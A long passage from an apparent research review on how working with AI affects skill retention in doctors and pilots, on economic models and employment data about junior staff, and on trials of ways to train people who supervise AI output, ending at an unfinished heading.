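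The article does not name the residents' study, but the description fits *Upskilling or deskilling?* by Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025). In that study, eight residents in Italy, four in their first year and four in their third, scored lung damage from COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They rated each of six areas from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 18. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores already on the screen.

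With AI, the residents' scores were closer to those agreed by five specialists, and the residents agreed more with one another. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.79 with AI on request and 0.81 with AI always visible. Residents who could request the AI's help did so 70% of the time.

AI improved the residents' work while they were using it. Savardi and colleagues call this improvement "upskilling", but they never tested the residents again without AI, so the study doesn't show that the residents became more skilled. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists show why that test is necessary, since they also did better with AI but kept almost none of the gain without it.

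The experiment does offer some evidence about supervision. When the AI's total was wrong by between two and three points, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. When it was wrong by more than three points, the residents' average error stayed below three. They seem to have noticed that the largest mistakes were implausible, much as the intensive care doctors described earlier rejected most of the extreme doses.

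There is some evidence that training with AI has a lasting benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the later, independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures. With only six people, the gap could easily come from differences between the individuals or their teachers. The randomised studies of novices in the previous section are better evidence on learning.

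### What airline pilots kept and lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and works out each step of the navigation.

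Flying an aircraft takes hand-eye skills, such as reading the instruments and moving the controls to hold a course, height and speed. It also takes cognitive skills, such as knowing where the aircraft is without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument has failed. In a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their cognitive skills.

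The airline pilots showed a similar pattern. The table gives the share of instructions they missed by an operationally significant amount while approaching the airport area. For the last column, the researchers switched off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.

| | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
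| Speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Height | 2% | 10% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were mostly intact, though they thought these skills had faded a little. Each percentage was based on only 48 instructions, so the test could have missed a moderate loss.

The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Nearly all of them could still tune in a radio beacon and fly to it. But they missed 5 of 32 assigned heights, by an average of almost 4,700 feet, compared with under 1,000 feet for the heights they missed while flying by hand along a programmed route. They also had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments after the researchers disabled the automatic warnings.

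Bainbridge had expected people who watch automated systems to lose the physical skills of manual control, but in these pilots the thinking that goes with those skills had faded more. Differences in practice may also be part of the reason, since 11 of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, whereas none ever practised navigating by radio beacons alone.

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they could not measure how much anyone had forgotten or separate the effect of automation from that of age. All 16 pilots said they had received considerable training in both kinds of skill, so they had probably learnt to navigate this way at some point.

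### Guidance on flying by hand

US aviation rules already allow for some skills fading faster than others. As Casner and colleagues explain, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in conditions clear enough to navigate by sight. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thought.

These limits apply to pilots who stop flying, but airline pilots fly often and leave much of the work to automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addressed this in *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular it lists as active. Werfelman reports in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (2022) that the FAA drafted the circular because flight crews still had difficulty managing automation. The circular recommends practices to airlines and training centres, covering both monitoring and manual flying.

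According to a passage quoted in *AC 120-123*, a thread on the pilots' forum Jetcareers, airlines should encourage pilots to fly by hand. This should include, at least periodically, the whole departure and arrival, and potentially the entire flight. The passage also lists equipment to switch off, such as the autopilot alone, or the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle together.

Those combinations mainly exercise the hand-eye skills that Casner and colleagues found mostly intact. None of the quoted examples involves navigating without the flight computer, where the pilots had more serious problems. An employer who adopted regular practice without AI would therefore need to choose which part of the AI's work people should practise.

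### Whether all skills fade alike

To find a polyp, an endoscopist has to steer the camera, expose the folds of the bowel and recognise what appears on the screen. In Poland, endoscopists failed to reach the far end of the large bowel in 4 of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 8 of 648 afterwards, so they could still steer the camera almost as reliably. If they did become worse at finding polyps, the cause was more likely to be how they searched or how thoroughly they exposed the lining.

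Visual detection may depend heavily on attention. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI. People who search less of the screen will miss growths they could recognise. This kind of decline could begin within weeks and end as quickly, whereas pilots gradually forget a procedure they have not used for years.

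The evidence on reasoning comes almost entirely from pilots, and it is unclear how well it applies to a doctor making a diagnosis or a lawyer judging a clause. Sánchez bases the main conclusions of a review of AI in diagnosis on nine studies, of which only the Polish colonoscopy study is about retaining skill. A doctor could still recognise a disease at a glance but become slower at working through an unusual case, and a test of detection would not reveal that decline.

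These tests all measure unaided performance, so they are most relevant to supervisors who have to take over when the AI is unavailable. A supervisor who checks the AI's work needs to find the growths it misses while it is still marking others. None of the colonoscopy studies reported how often endoscopists did this, so people could keep their unaided skill and become worse supervisors without the studies detecting it.

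Active supervision might help preserve reasoning skills. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. How often their minds wandered while using automation was associated with how well they did on the cognitive tasks. The researchers concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they follow what the automation is doing, for instance by working out for themselves when the aircraft should start to descend. But pilots who are good at navigation may also find it easier to stay interested, and a single simulator session cannot show which came first.

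## Economic models and employment data on junior staff

The experienced endoscopists in the previous section learnt their work before they had AI. Their successors will need training too, but employers may not provide it, even if they expect to need supervisors later. Economists have modelled why this might happen, and have used payroll records and online CVs to track how many young people employers hire. Young people's employment has weakened in occupations where AI can do much of the work, but researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

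### Why a firm may not train the supervisors it needs

The economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay to teach skills that other employers can use, because a rival can hire the workers once they are trained. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that firms get round this by giving juniors work that earns money while they learn. A law firm, for example, can charge $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews.

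In an invented example, training a junior lawyer to supervise AI costs a firm £60,000. A trained supervisor is worth £100,000 more than their pay to whichever firm employs them, but half of trainees leave as soon as they finish. The firm therefore expects to gain only £50,000, less than the training costs. If the junior's contract reviews bring in £30,000 during the training, the net cost falls to £30,000 and the firm goes ahead. If AI then does those reviews for almost nothing, the net cost returns to about £60,000 and the firm stops training. The £100,000 benefit still exceeds the cost, but the firm can expect half of it to go to other firms.

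The junior could save the deal by paying the firm £10,000. Many juniors could not afford to, and a bank may refuse to lend them the money because it cannot repossess a skill.

### Ide's model of who learns from whom

Ide models this problem in a whole economy. In the June 2026 version, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each novice works for one expert, and each expert who produces anything needs more than one novice. A novice absorbs the expert's tacit knowledge by working beside them, and in the next period has the same skill the expert had.

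In Ide's model, novices accept lower wages to work for better experts because they will earn more later. Wages cannot fall below zero, however, and novices have no savings and cannot borrow, so the best experts have more applicants than places. Ide compares this with elite consultancies such as McKinsey, which accepts 0.6% of applicants, but acknowledges that firms also turn people away because some applicants are better than others.

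Each expert's work involves N units of routine tasks. Machines can do I of them, and do them better than novices, so each expert hires N − I novices. An expert of skill q produces q × m^I × h^(N−I), where m and h are the productivity of machines and novices. Because each working expert passes their skill on to several novices, the best methods spread, and in the long run output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ per period. The exponent θ is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

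If machines can do more of the routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. Output rises at once because the machines are more productive and the novices they replace can work for experts who previously had none. But those experts are less skilled, so the novices learn less and later pass on less to their own novices.

Ide illustrates this in a chart, using assumed numbers rather than estimates from data. Ide assumes that each expert needs 1.7 novices before the change and 1.2 after it, that machines are twice as productive as novices, and that θ is 0.5. Growth per period then falls from about 30% to about 10%. Compared with what it would have been without the change, output is 68% higher at first, about the same after three periods and 16% lower after four.

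Every novice has a job throughout. The best experts have little reason to prevent the loss, because novices cannot pay them to keep a place open. Ide shows that automation can therefore make society worse off overall if people give enough weight to the future.

### A toy example with two experts

In this invented example, one expert has a skill of 10 and employs four novices, while another has a skill of 6 and employs none. Automation then halves the better expert's need for novices, and two of the four go to work for the other expert.

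| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the expert of skill 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Novices with the expert of skill 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Junior jobs | 4 | 4 |
| Average skill of the next generation | 10 | 8 |

Anyone who counted junior jobs would see no change. Output might even rise at first, since two experts are now producing instead of one.

With only two experts, the loss lasts a single generation. The next generation includes two experts of skill 10, who need two novices each, so all four new novices can learn from them. Automation has only delayed the spread of the best methods. In Ide's model the delays add up because Ide assumes that skill has no upper limit, so there is always someone more skilled whose methods have yet to spread. In an occupation where the best people are only a little better than the rest, the loss would be smaller and might not last.

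### When experts can take on more novices

Automation can also free experts' time. Suppose the expert of skill 10 can now run two projects at once, each needing two novices. All four novices stay, and the next generation's average skill is 10. With three projects, the expert would have room for six novices.

In an extension of the model, Ide calculates the number of novices per expert by dividing the novices needed per project by the expert's time per project. An expert ends up with more novices only if automation cuts the expert's time by a larger proportion than the number of novices needed. This will not happen if the machines are barely better than novices and so save the expert little time, or if the tasks left to novices delay the whole project.

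Ide assumes that a more productive machine needs less supervision per task, which is doubtful for AI agents. At the software company that doubled its output, described earlier, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. Checking AI may use up the time experts need to take on more juniors.

Other changes could also offset the loss. An expert with fewer novices may teach each one better, and new technology may create tasks that only people can do. If the automated tasks never taught novices anything, removing them does no harm.

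Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but there is little direct evidence that AI moves juniors to worse mentors. The evidence that mentors and first jobs matter comes from research on other subjects. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues (2026), who studied office closures at a large American firm and found that younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Oyer (2006) found that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were still less productive researchers years later.

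### When an apprenticeship still pays both sides

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) examine whether a senior still gains from training a junior. The junior cannot pay in advance or make a binding promise to pay later, so the senior passes on knowledge slowly and profits from the junior's work in the meantime.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes AI as raising both a floor and a ceiling in this bargain. The floor rises because AI does the menial work, so juniors have to know more before they are useful to the senior. AI can also raise the ceiling by making fully trained people more productive, which gives the senior more reason to train them.

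Garicano and Rayo combine the two effects in an "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. They prove that if the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, the senior has less knowledge to sell, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI may end the career path.

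For example, suppose a trained lawyer produces £160,000 of work a year and a novice who can just outperform AI produces £40,000, a ratio of 4. If AI improves until a novice has to produce £80,000 to outperform it, the ratio falls to 2. If the same improvement also raises the trained lawyer's output to £240,000, the ratio is 3 and the bargain is safe.

A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose the senior keeps everything the junior produces during training, the junior can leave at any time, and the interest rate r is 10% a year. With seven years of training left, the senior cannot let the junior's output rise above about half of a trained person's, or the junior would do better to leave. Longer training gives the senior more years of work but requires the junior to start at a lower output. If training lasts T years, the senior's total gain in today's money is T × e^(−rT) times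 a trained person's yearly output. The gain is highest when T is 1/r, or ten years, and the junior then starts at 1/e, or 37%, of a trained person's output.

If AI can do only work below the junior's starting level, it does not affect the bargain between senior and junior. If it can do more, the senior has to start the junior at a higher level and train them for less time.

| Share of a trained person's output that AI can match | Ratio | Length of training | Senior's gain compared with before AI |
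|---|---|---|---|
| 37% or less | 2.72 or more | 10 years | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 7 years | 94% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2 years | 49% |

These figures exclude the cost of teaching and are based on the assumption that AI does not make trained people more productive. They suggest that when the ratio drops below 2.72, the senior loses little on an apprenticeship at first, then much more as AI approaches the level of a trained person.

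An employer might face the problems in both models, with some seniors no longer training anyone and the best of the others training fewer people. Because the models differ, so do the proposed remedies. Kellogg Insight suggests having trainees work for lower pay for a time after they qualify, or government grants and loans, though it notes that these are costly. Rayo prefers that universities teach general principles, so graduates start above the level of AI and can judge its output. Ide suggests subsidising junior jobs that come with good mentors, or taxing or limiting some uses of AI that replace juniors.

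### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most recent employment figures. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that were in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

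Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

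The gap came from slower hiring. Young people in exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs, so those already employed were mostly able to keep learning, but people who would have started after them missed out.

The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Young people's employment also weakened in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. This fits the idea that AI replaces what juniors know and complements what seniors know. But the researchers classified occupations, not people, so the result does not show what any individual had learnt.

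### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

Employers in an occupation exposed to AI may not all use it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms rather than occupations, using the online CVs of 65 million American workers from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, accounting for 3.7% of firms but about 16% of jobs.

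Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment showed no such break. When the researchers instead measured from each firm's first advertisement of this kind, junior employment was 8% lower after eight quarters.

Slower hiring again accounted for the decline. Fewer juniors left the adopters than before, and slightly more were promoted, but both changes were too small to matter much. Adopters' advertisements for junior jobs also became less likely to list tasks that AI can do.

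The decline began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release, given that firms usually take longer to automate work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those employers expected too much of AI, junior hiring may recover, but by then firms will have spent several years training fewer people.

Adopters are larger than other firms and may differ in ways that affect hiring. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for changes in each industry, and they found no sign that junior jobs at adopters were more sensitive to interest rates. Firms whose staff use AI without a specialist to introduce it count as non-adopters, which would tend to understate the difference between the two groups.

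Hosseini and Lichtinger also describe Swedish research that compared occupations within the same employers. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT's release.

### Evidence for other causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap they found. They tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, this time at firms in the data since 2018. The table shows how far young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed.

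| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Working from home | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for interest rates, which rose in the United States in 2022 and 2023 just as ChatGPT was spreading, hardly changes the gap. Adjusting for education halves it, and what remains could be due to chance. Employers may have hired fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI is the reason, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers are trying to measure.

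Timing is another problem, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) indicates. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job advertisements in highly exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, then fell by about as much for senior roles as for junior ones. The decline began before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have started it. An equal cut in advertisements could still hurt young people more, because they need to be hired, whereas most older workers already have jobs.

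Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. They argue that young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than a return to normal. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

National surveys show a smaller and less certain gap than the payroll records. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a government survey of American households from 2018 to 2026. It compares people aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49, both in the occupations most exposed to AI and in other occupations. In two checks on the main result, the relative decline for young people ranges from about 5% to 11%, but each estimate is also consistent with no decline. Young people's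 employment in exposed occupations stayed roughly level or grew slightly, so the gap came mainly from growth elsewhere.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their revised paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the difference between data sources raises doubts about how far their result applies to the whole economy. They also report that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they do the analysis.

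American government records indicate that young people's employment has fallen, but not that AI is the only cause. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reports that Tucker (2026) found a 12.4% fall in employment among people aged 22 to 24 up to mid-2025 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

The strongest evidence against blaming AI comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason for the decline in young people's employment. The decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. This seems to contradict the American comparison of firms. The results may differ because encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into the firm's work, or because the two countries' labour markets differ.

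Several independent sources show young people falling behind in work exposed to AI, so the decline is probably real, at least in the United States. Its size is uncertain, and how much of it is due to AI is even less certain.

### What job counts leave out

None of these researchers tested how well anyone worked without AI or how many AI errors they caught. Hiring numbers don't show how well juniors are trained, since a firm that hires half as many might train each of them better, while one that hires as many as ever might have them approve AI output all day. Fan similarly points out that records of AI use show people using skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones.

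The employment data also do not show whom juniors learn from, which is what matters in Ide's model. If the juniors whom large adopters turned away found jobs at smaller firms, the total number of junior jobs might hardly change, but a comparison of adopters with other firms would still show a decline. Ide mentions anecdotal reports of graduates joining mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them, but nobody has systematically tracked where such graduates go or how skilled they become.

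The models cannot supply this evidence, because they assume the kind of learning they analyse. In Ide's basic model, novices can learn only by working beside an expert. If people could learn as much from practice cases or records of experts' decisions, losing a place beside the best expert would matter less. Ide accepts that AI might make expert knowledge easier to learn. The tutoring experiment described earlier offers some support for this, because guidance drawn from experts' replies helped novices, but it tested only short replies to children.

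Ide's model also leaves out AI errors that someone has to catch, because in the model experts direct the work and machines do their tasks reliably. Ide discusses checking AI only in a footnote, where he suggests that people will still need judgement to tell when its output is reliable. The model gives a reason to expect too few places for junior staff beside the best experts, but no reason to think that supervisors can acquire this judgement only there.

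## Trials of methods for training supervisors

If AI leaves juniors with fewer chances to work alongside good experts, employers may try to teach supervision directly. Researchers have tested several methods, from a one-sentence warning to fake weapons inserted into airport X-ray images. Some methods teach people about AI or about how they use it, and others give them practice at judging cases. Most of the trials tested people within an hour of the training, so they cannot show whether its effects last.

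### Warnings about AI error

The simplest method is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 616 people. Participants played doctors looking for an invented disease. Each image showed dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common, so anyone who looked carefully could get it right. An invented AI system suggested a diagnosis for each of the first 60 images. It was wrong about ten, all with the same proportions of dark and light cells. Participants then judged 25 more images without the AI's help, and five of these images had those proportions.

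In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
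|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

With the same wording, the general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Simply pooling the two experiments gives error rates of about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so a modest benefit is plausible. Stating the error rate seemed to work better than stating the success rate, but the difference was not significant.

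Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning helped people once the AI was off. At that stage, only the unwarned group's error rate differed significantly from that of people who had never had the AI. But this is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The third experiment is much better evidence of mis-skilling. People who had worked with the AI without a warning later made its mistake in 24% of cases when working alone, compared with 6% for people who had never seen its advice. They had all shown in a practice round that they could do the task. But the researchers tested them only minutes later, and the habit may have worn off after that.

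In the first experiment, all three groups did about equally well on the images that the AI got right, so the warnings did not simply make people suspicious of everything. But this task was easy enough to do just by looking. A warning can only prompt people to use knowledge they already have, so it cannot help a trainee who does not know what a tumour looks like. This may be why 20 hours of AI literacy training did not protect the doctors in the trial described earlier, who had much harder cases to diagnose.

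### Feedback on how people use AI

Besides being warned before they start, people can get feedback on their own behaviour as they work. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues gave 704 adults ten fraction problems to practise on and then six to solve without AI. During practice, most participants had an AI assistant that gave complete answers only when asked.

After each practice problem, some participants read a short message, written by a language model, about how they had just used the assistant. It explained what this meant for their practice and suggested something to notice next time, without telling them to use the assistant less. Others earned more points the more of the work they did themselves. A correct answer was worth ten points if they had asked for no more than general guidance, but one point if they had asked for the full answer.

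| Group | Practice problems where people asked for the full answer | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

When working without AI, the two groups that had received feedback together scored about 66%, compared with 60% for the two AI groups that had not. This difference was significant on the one-sided test that the researchers had planned, but would narrowly miss significance on the more usual two-sided test. The groups with feedback also did no better than people who had practised without AI. The feedback therefore at most prevented practice with AI from lowering scores. It is uncertain whether such practice lowered them at all, because the group with AI alone did not score significantly lower than the group without AI.

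The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. People who received it were about as likely as the AI-only group to ask for a full answer at least once. But after doing so, they asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% without feedback. Their predictions of their own scores did not improve significantly. The points, by contrast, made people use the assistant less overall without improving their results.

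This assistant gave correct answers, so participants had no errors to catch. A message for supervisors might instead tell them that they had approved each of the last 30 outputs in under ten seconds. That might slow them down, but this experiment did not test whether they would then find more errors.

### Practice with an AI that understates its confidence

Supervisors also have to decide when to ask for help, which requires knowing how likely they are to be wrong. A person is well calibrated if, for example, they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an attempt to teach calibration to 300 novices, who estimated the probability that a white blood cell was of an immature type that can indicate cancer.

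Participants first judged 100 images and learnt the right answer after each one. They then practised on images where they saw an AI's judgement after giving their own. Finally, they judged another 120 without AI or feedback. The AI was right 94% of the time for everyone, but three groups saw its judgements in different forms. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learnt from human estimates. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match the AI's accuracy, most of them close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the AI's answer.

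Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often the cells turned out to be of that type fell from 0.063 to 0.041, equivalent to a typical gap shrinking from about 25 percentage points to 20. People had started out far too confident, and the overcautious AI made them give fewer extreme answers.

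The training did not make participants noticeably better at recognising the cells. Accuracy began at about 70% and rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups. Participants probably became less sure of all their answers instead of learning which cells were hard to judge. That helps overconfident people, but people who already doubt themselves too much might get worse.

The AI's caution came from its training, so the researchers did not have to distort it. An employer who deliberately understated a system's confidence for trainees would have to stop before the trainees began real supervision, when they need to know how reliable the system is. The final test took place in the same session and did not ask anyone to accept or reject an AI's output, so the method's value for supervisors is still uncertain.

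### AI that assesses the learner's own attempt

AI can also judge a trainee's work. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort someone with a problem, such as losing a job. An AI system played that person in three text conversations of about four minutes each. After the first two, some participants received personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human expert, some had both and the rest had neither.

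| Training | Average gain over no training, in standard deviations | People who clearly improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The last column counts only people whose scores rose by more than measurement error would likely explain. The AI coach produced a large average gain, but only about one person in five improved enough for an employer to be confident that the coach had helped them.

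GPT-4o coached the participants and scored their conversations using the same criteria, so participants may partly have learnt how to get high scores from GPT-4o. Kumar and colleagues checked this by asking 150 people to compare pairs of conversations. These people preferred the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores were one point apart, and 73% when they were five points apart. Coaching raised scores by an average of 2.9 points, which suggests that people would prefer the coached conversation roughly 60% of the time. Kumar and colleagues estimated about two-thirds.

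Participants were poor judges of their own performance. Although 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", the AI scorer's rating matched theirs in only 9% of cases. People who misjudge themselves this badly will learn little from practising alone. The programmers who were confident about code with hidden defects had a similar problem.

Fan groups this trial with the one on hint-giving tutors because both randomly assigned the part that AI played in learning. In Kumar's version, the learner does all the work before the AI responds. A law firm could teach supervision the same way, by having trainees mark up a flawed contract and then asking an AI coach to compare their comments with an expert's. The coach would need the expert's comments, because without them it might overlook the same fault as the system that drafted the contract and praise a trainee who missed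 it. Kumar's participants finished in about 20 minutes, and nobody tested them again later.

### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have used planted errors on working staff for many years. A security screener has seconds to decide whether an X-rayed bag needs a further search, and may never see a real bomb. So threat image projection software adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual, then receives feedback, and the system records whether they caught the false threat.

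*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports use these images to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate, or catch rate, is too low must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work. EU law is much more specific about baggage screeners than about the people who will check high-risk AI.

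At the European airport in this study, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats on average. Other research has found that screeners who do well on planted threats also do well on a certification test, so the hit rate is useful for comparing screeners. It is a poor estimate of how many real threats they would catch. Fifty-one screeners at the airport rated 600 of the images and considered 34% unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay in plain view where no attacker would leave them. Screeners considered 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

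Riz à Porta and colleagues expect unrealistic threats to be easier to find, which would inflate the hit rate. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of a fake instead of a weapon. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from different screeners and threats, but it shows how much two measures of the same job can differ.

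The hit rate also leaves out false alarms. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* notes that a screener's decision determines whether staff search a bag again, so an airport can estimate false alarms separately by counting the searches that find nothing. An organisation that supervises AI would need a similar second check on rejected outputs.

### Whether planted targets improve detection

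Riz à Porta and colleagues did not compare screeners with and without planted threats. The evidence that planting threats improves detection comes mainly from laboratory experiments in which people miss more targets when targets become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that this change alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%. This happens mainly because people become less willing to say they have found a target, not less able to tell it from its surroundings. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rarer.

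The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common. Chen and Howe (2016) describe the procedure in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Participants searched 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Between these, they searched ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and received feedback. They then missed rare targets no more often than common ones.

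But they also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising one. Two later experiments, one with baggage screeners and one with specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer, found that bursts improved recognition too. Whether or not bursts improve recognition, their effect wears off within a few dozen images. A supervisor who reviews 100 outputs a day would therefore need seeded errors several times a day, and an annual course would do little.

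Chen and Howe tested continuous planting of targets, using volunteers and simulated breast-screening images. They compared two arrangements that involved the same amount of work. In one, two people checked every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one person made the first check, and the time saved was used to check extra images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planting targets increased both hits and false alarms, but the volunteers' ability to tell targets from other shapes stayed about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. However, because they compared planting targets with having a second person check every image, their results do not show what planted targets would add for a supervisor who works alone.

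Feedback can make the problem worse. When targets are rare, feedback after every image mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on blood cell images in which such feedback made both novices and experts less willing to report a target. In a mammography experiment, feedback that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them too willing to report one. So an employer who tells a supervisor that each of the last 200 approvals was correct may be teaching them to approve the next one. Employers may do better to give feedback mainly on batches with many seeded errors, as Wolfe did.

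### Seeded errors in AI review

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, although to test AI reviewers and not to train people. The first set was so easy that AI models found nearly everything. Good errors required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes, so that a careful reader would notice something missing. A test for human supervisors should probably include omissions too, like those in the discharge summary described earlier.

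That test did not count false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design that does. The AI reviews four versions of each paper, one clean and three with four errors each, which may be subtle, clear or blatant. The clean copy shows how often the reviewer objects to sound work. If trainees took the same test, the three levels would show whether they had learnt to find subtle errors or only more of the blatant ones. The researchers caution that their planted errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally. An employer could come closer to that mix by reusing known mistakes made by its own AI system.

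### Scoring a trainee on 100 outputs

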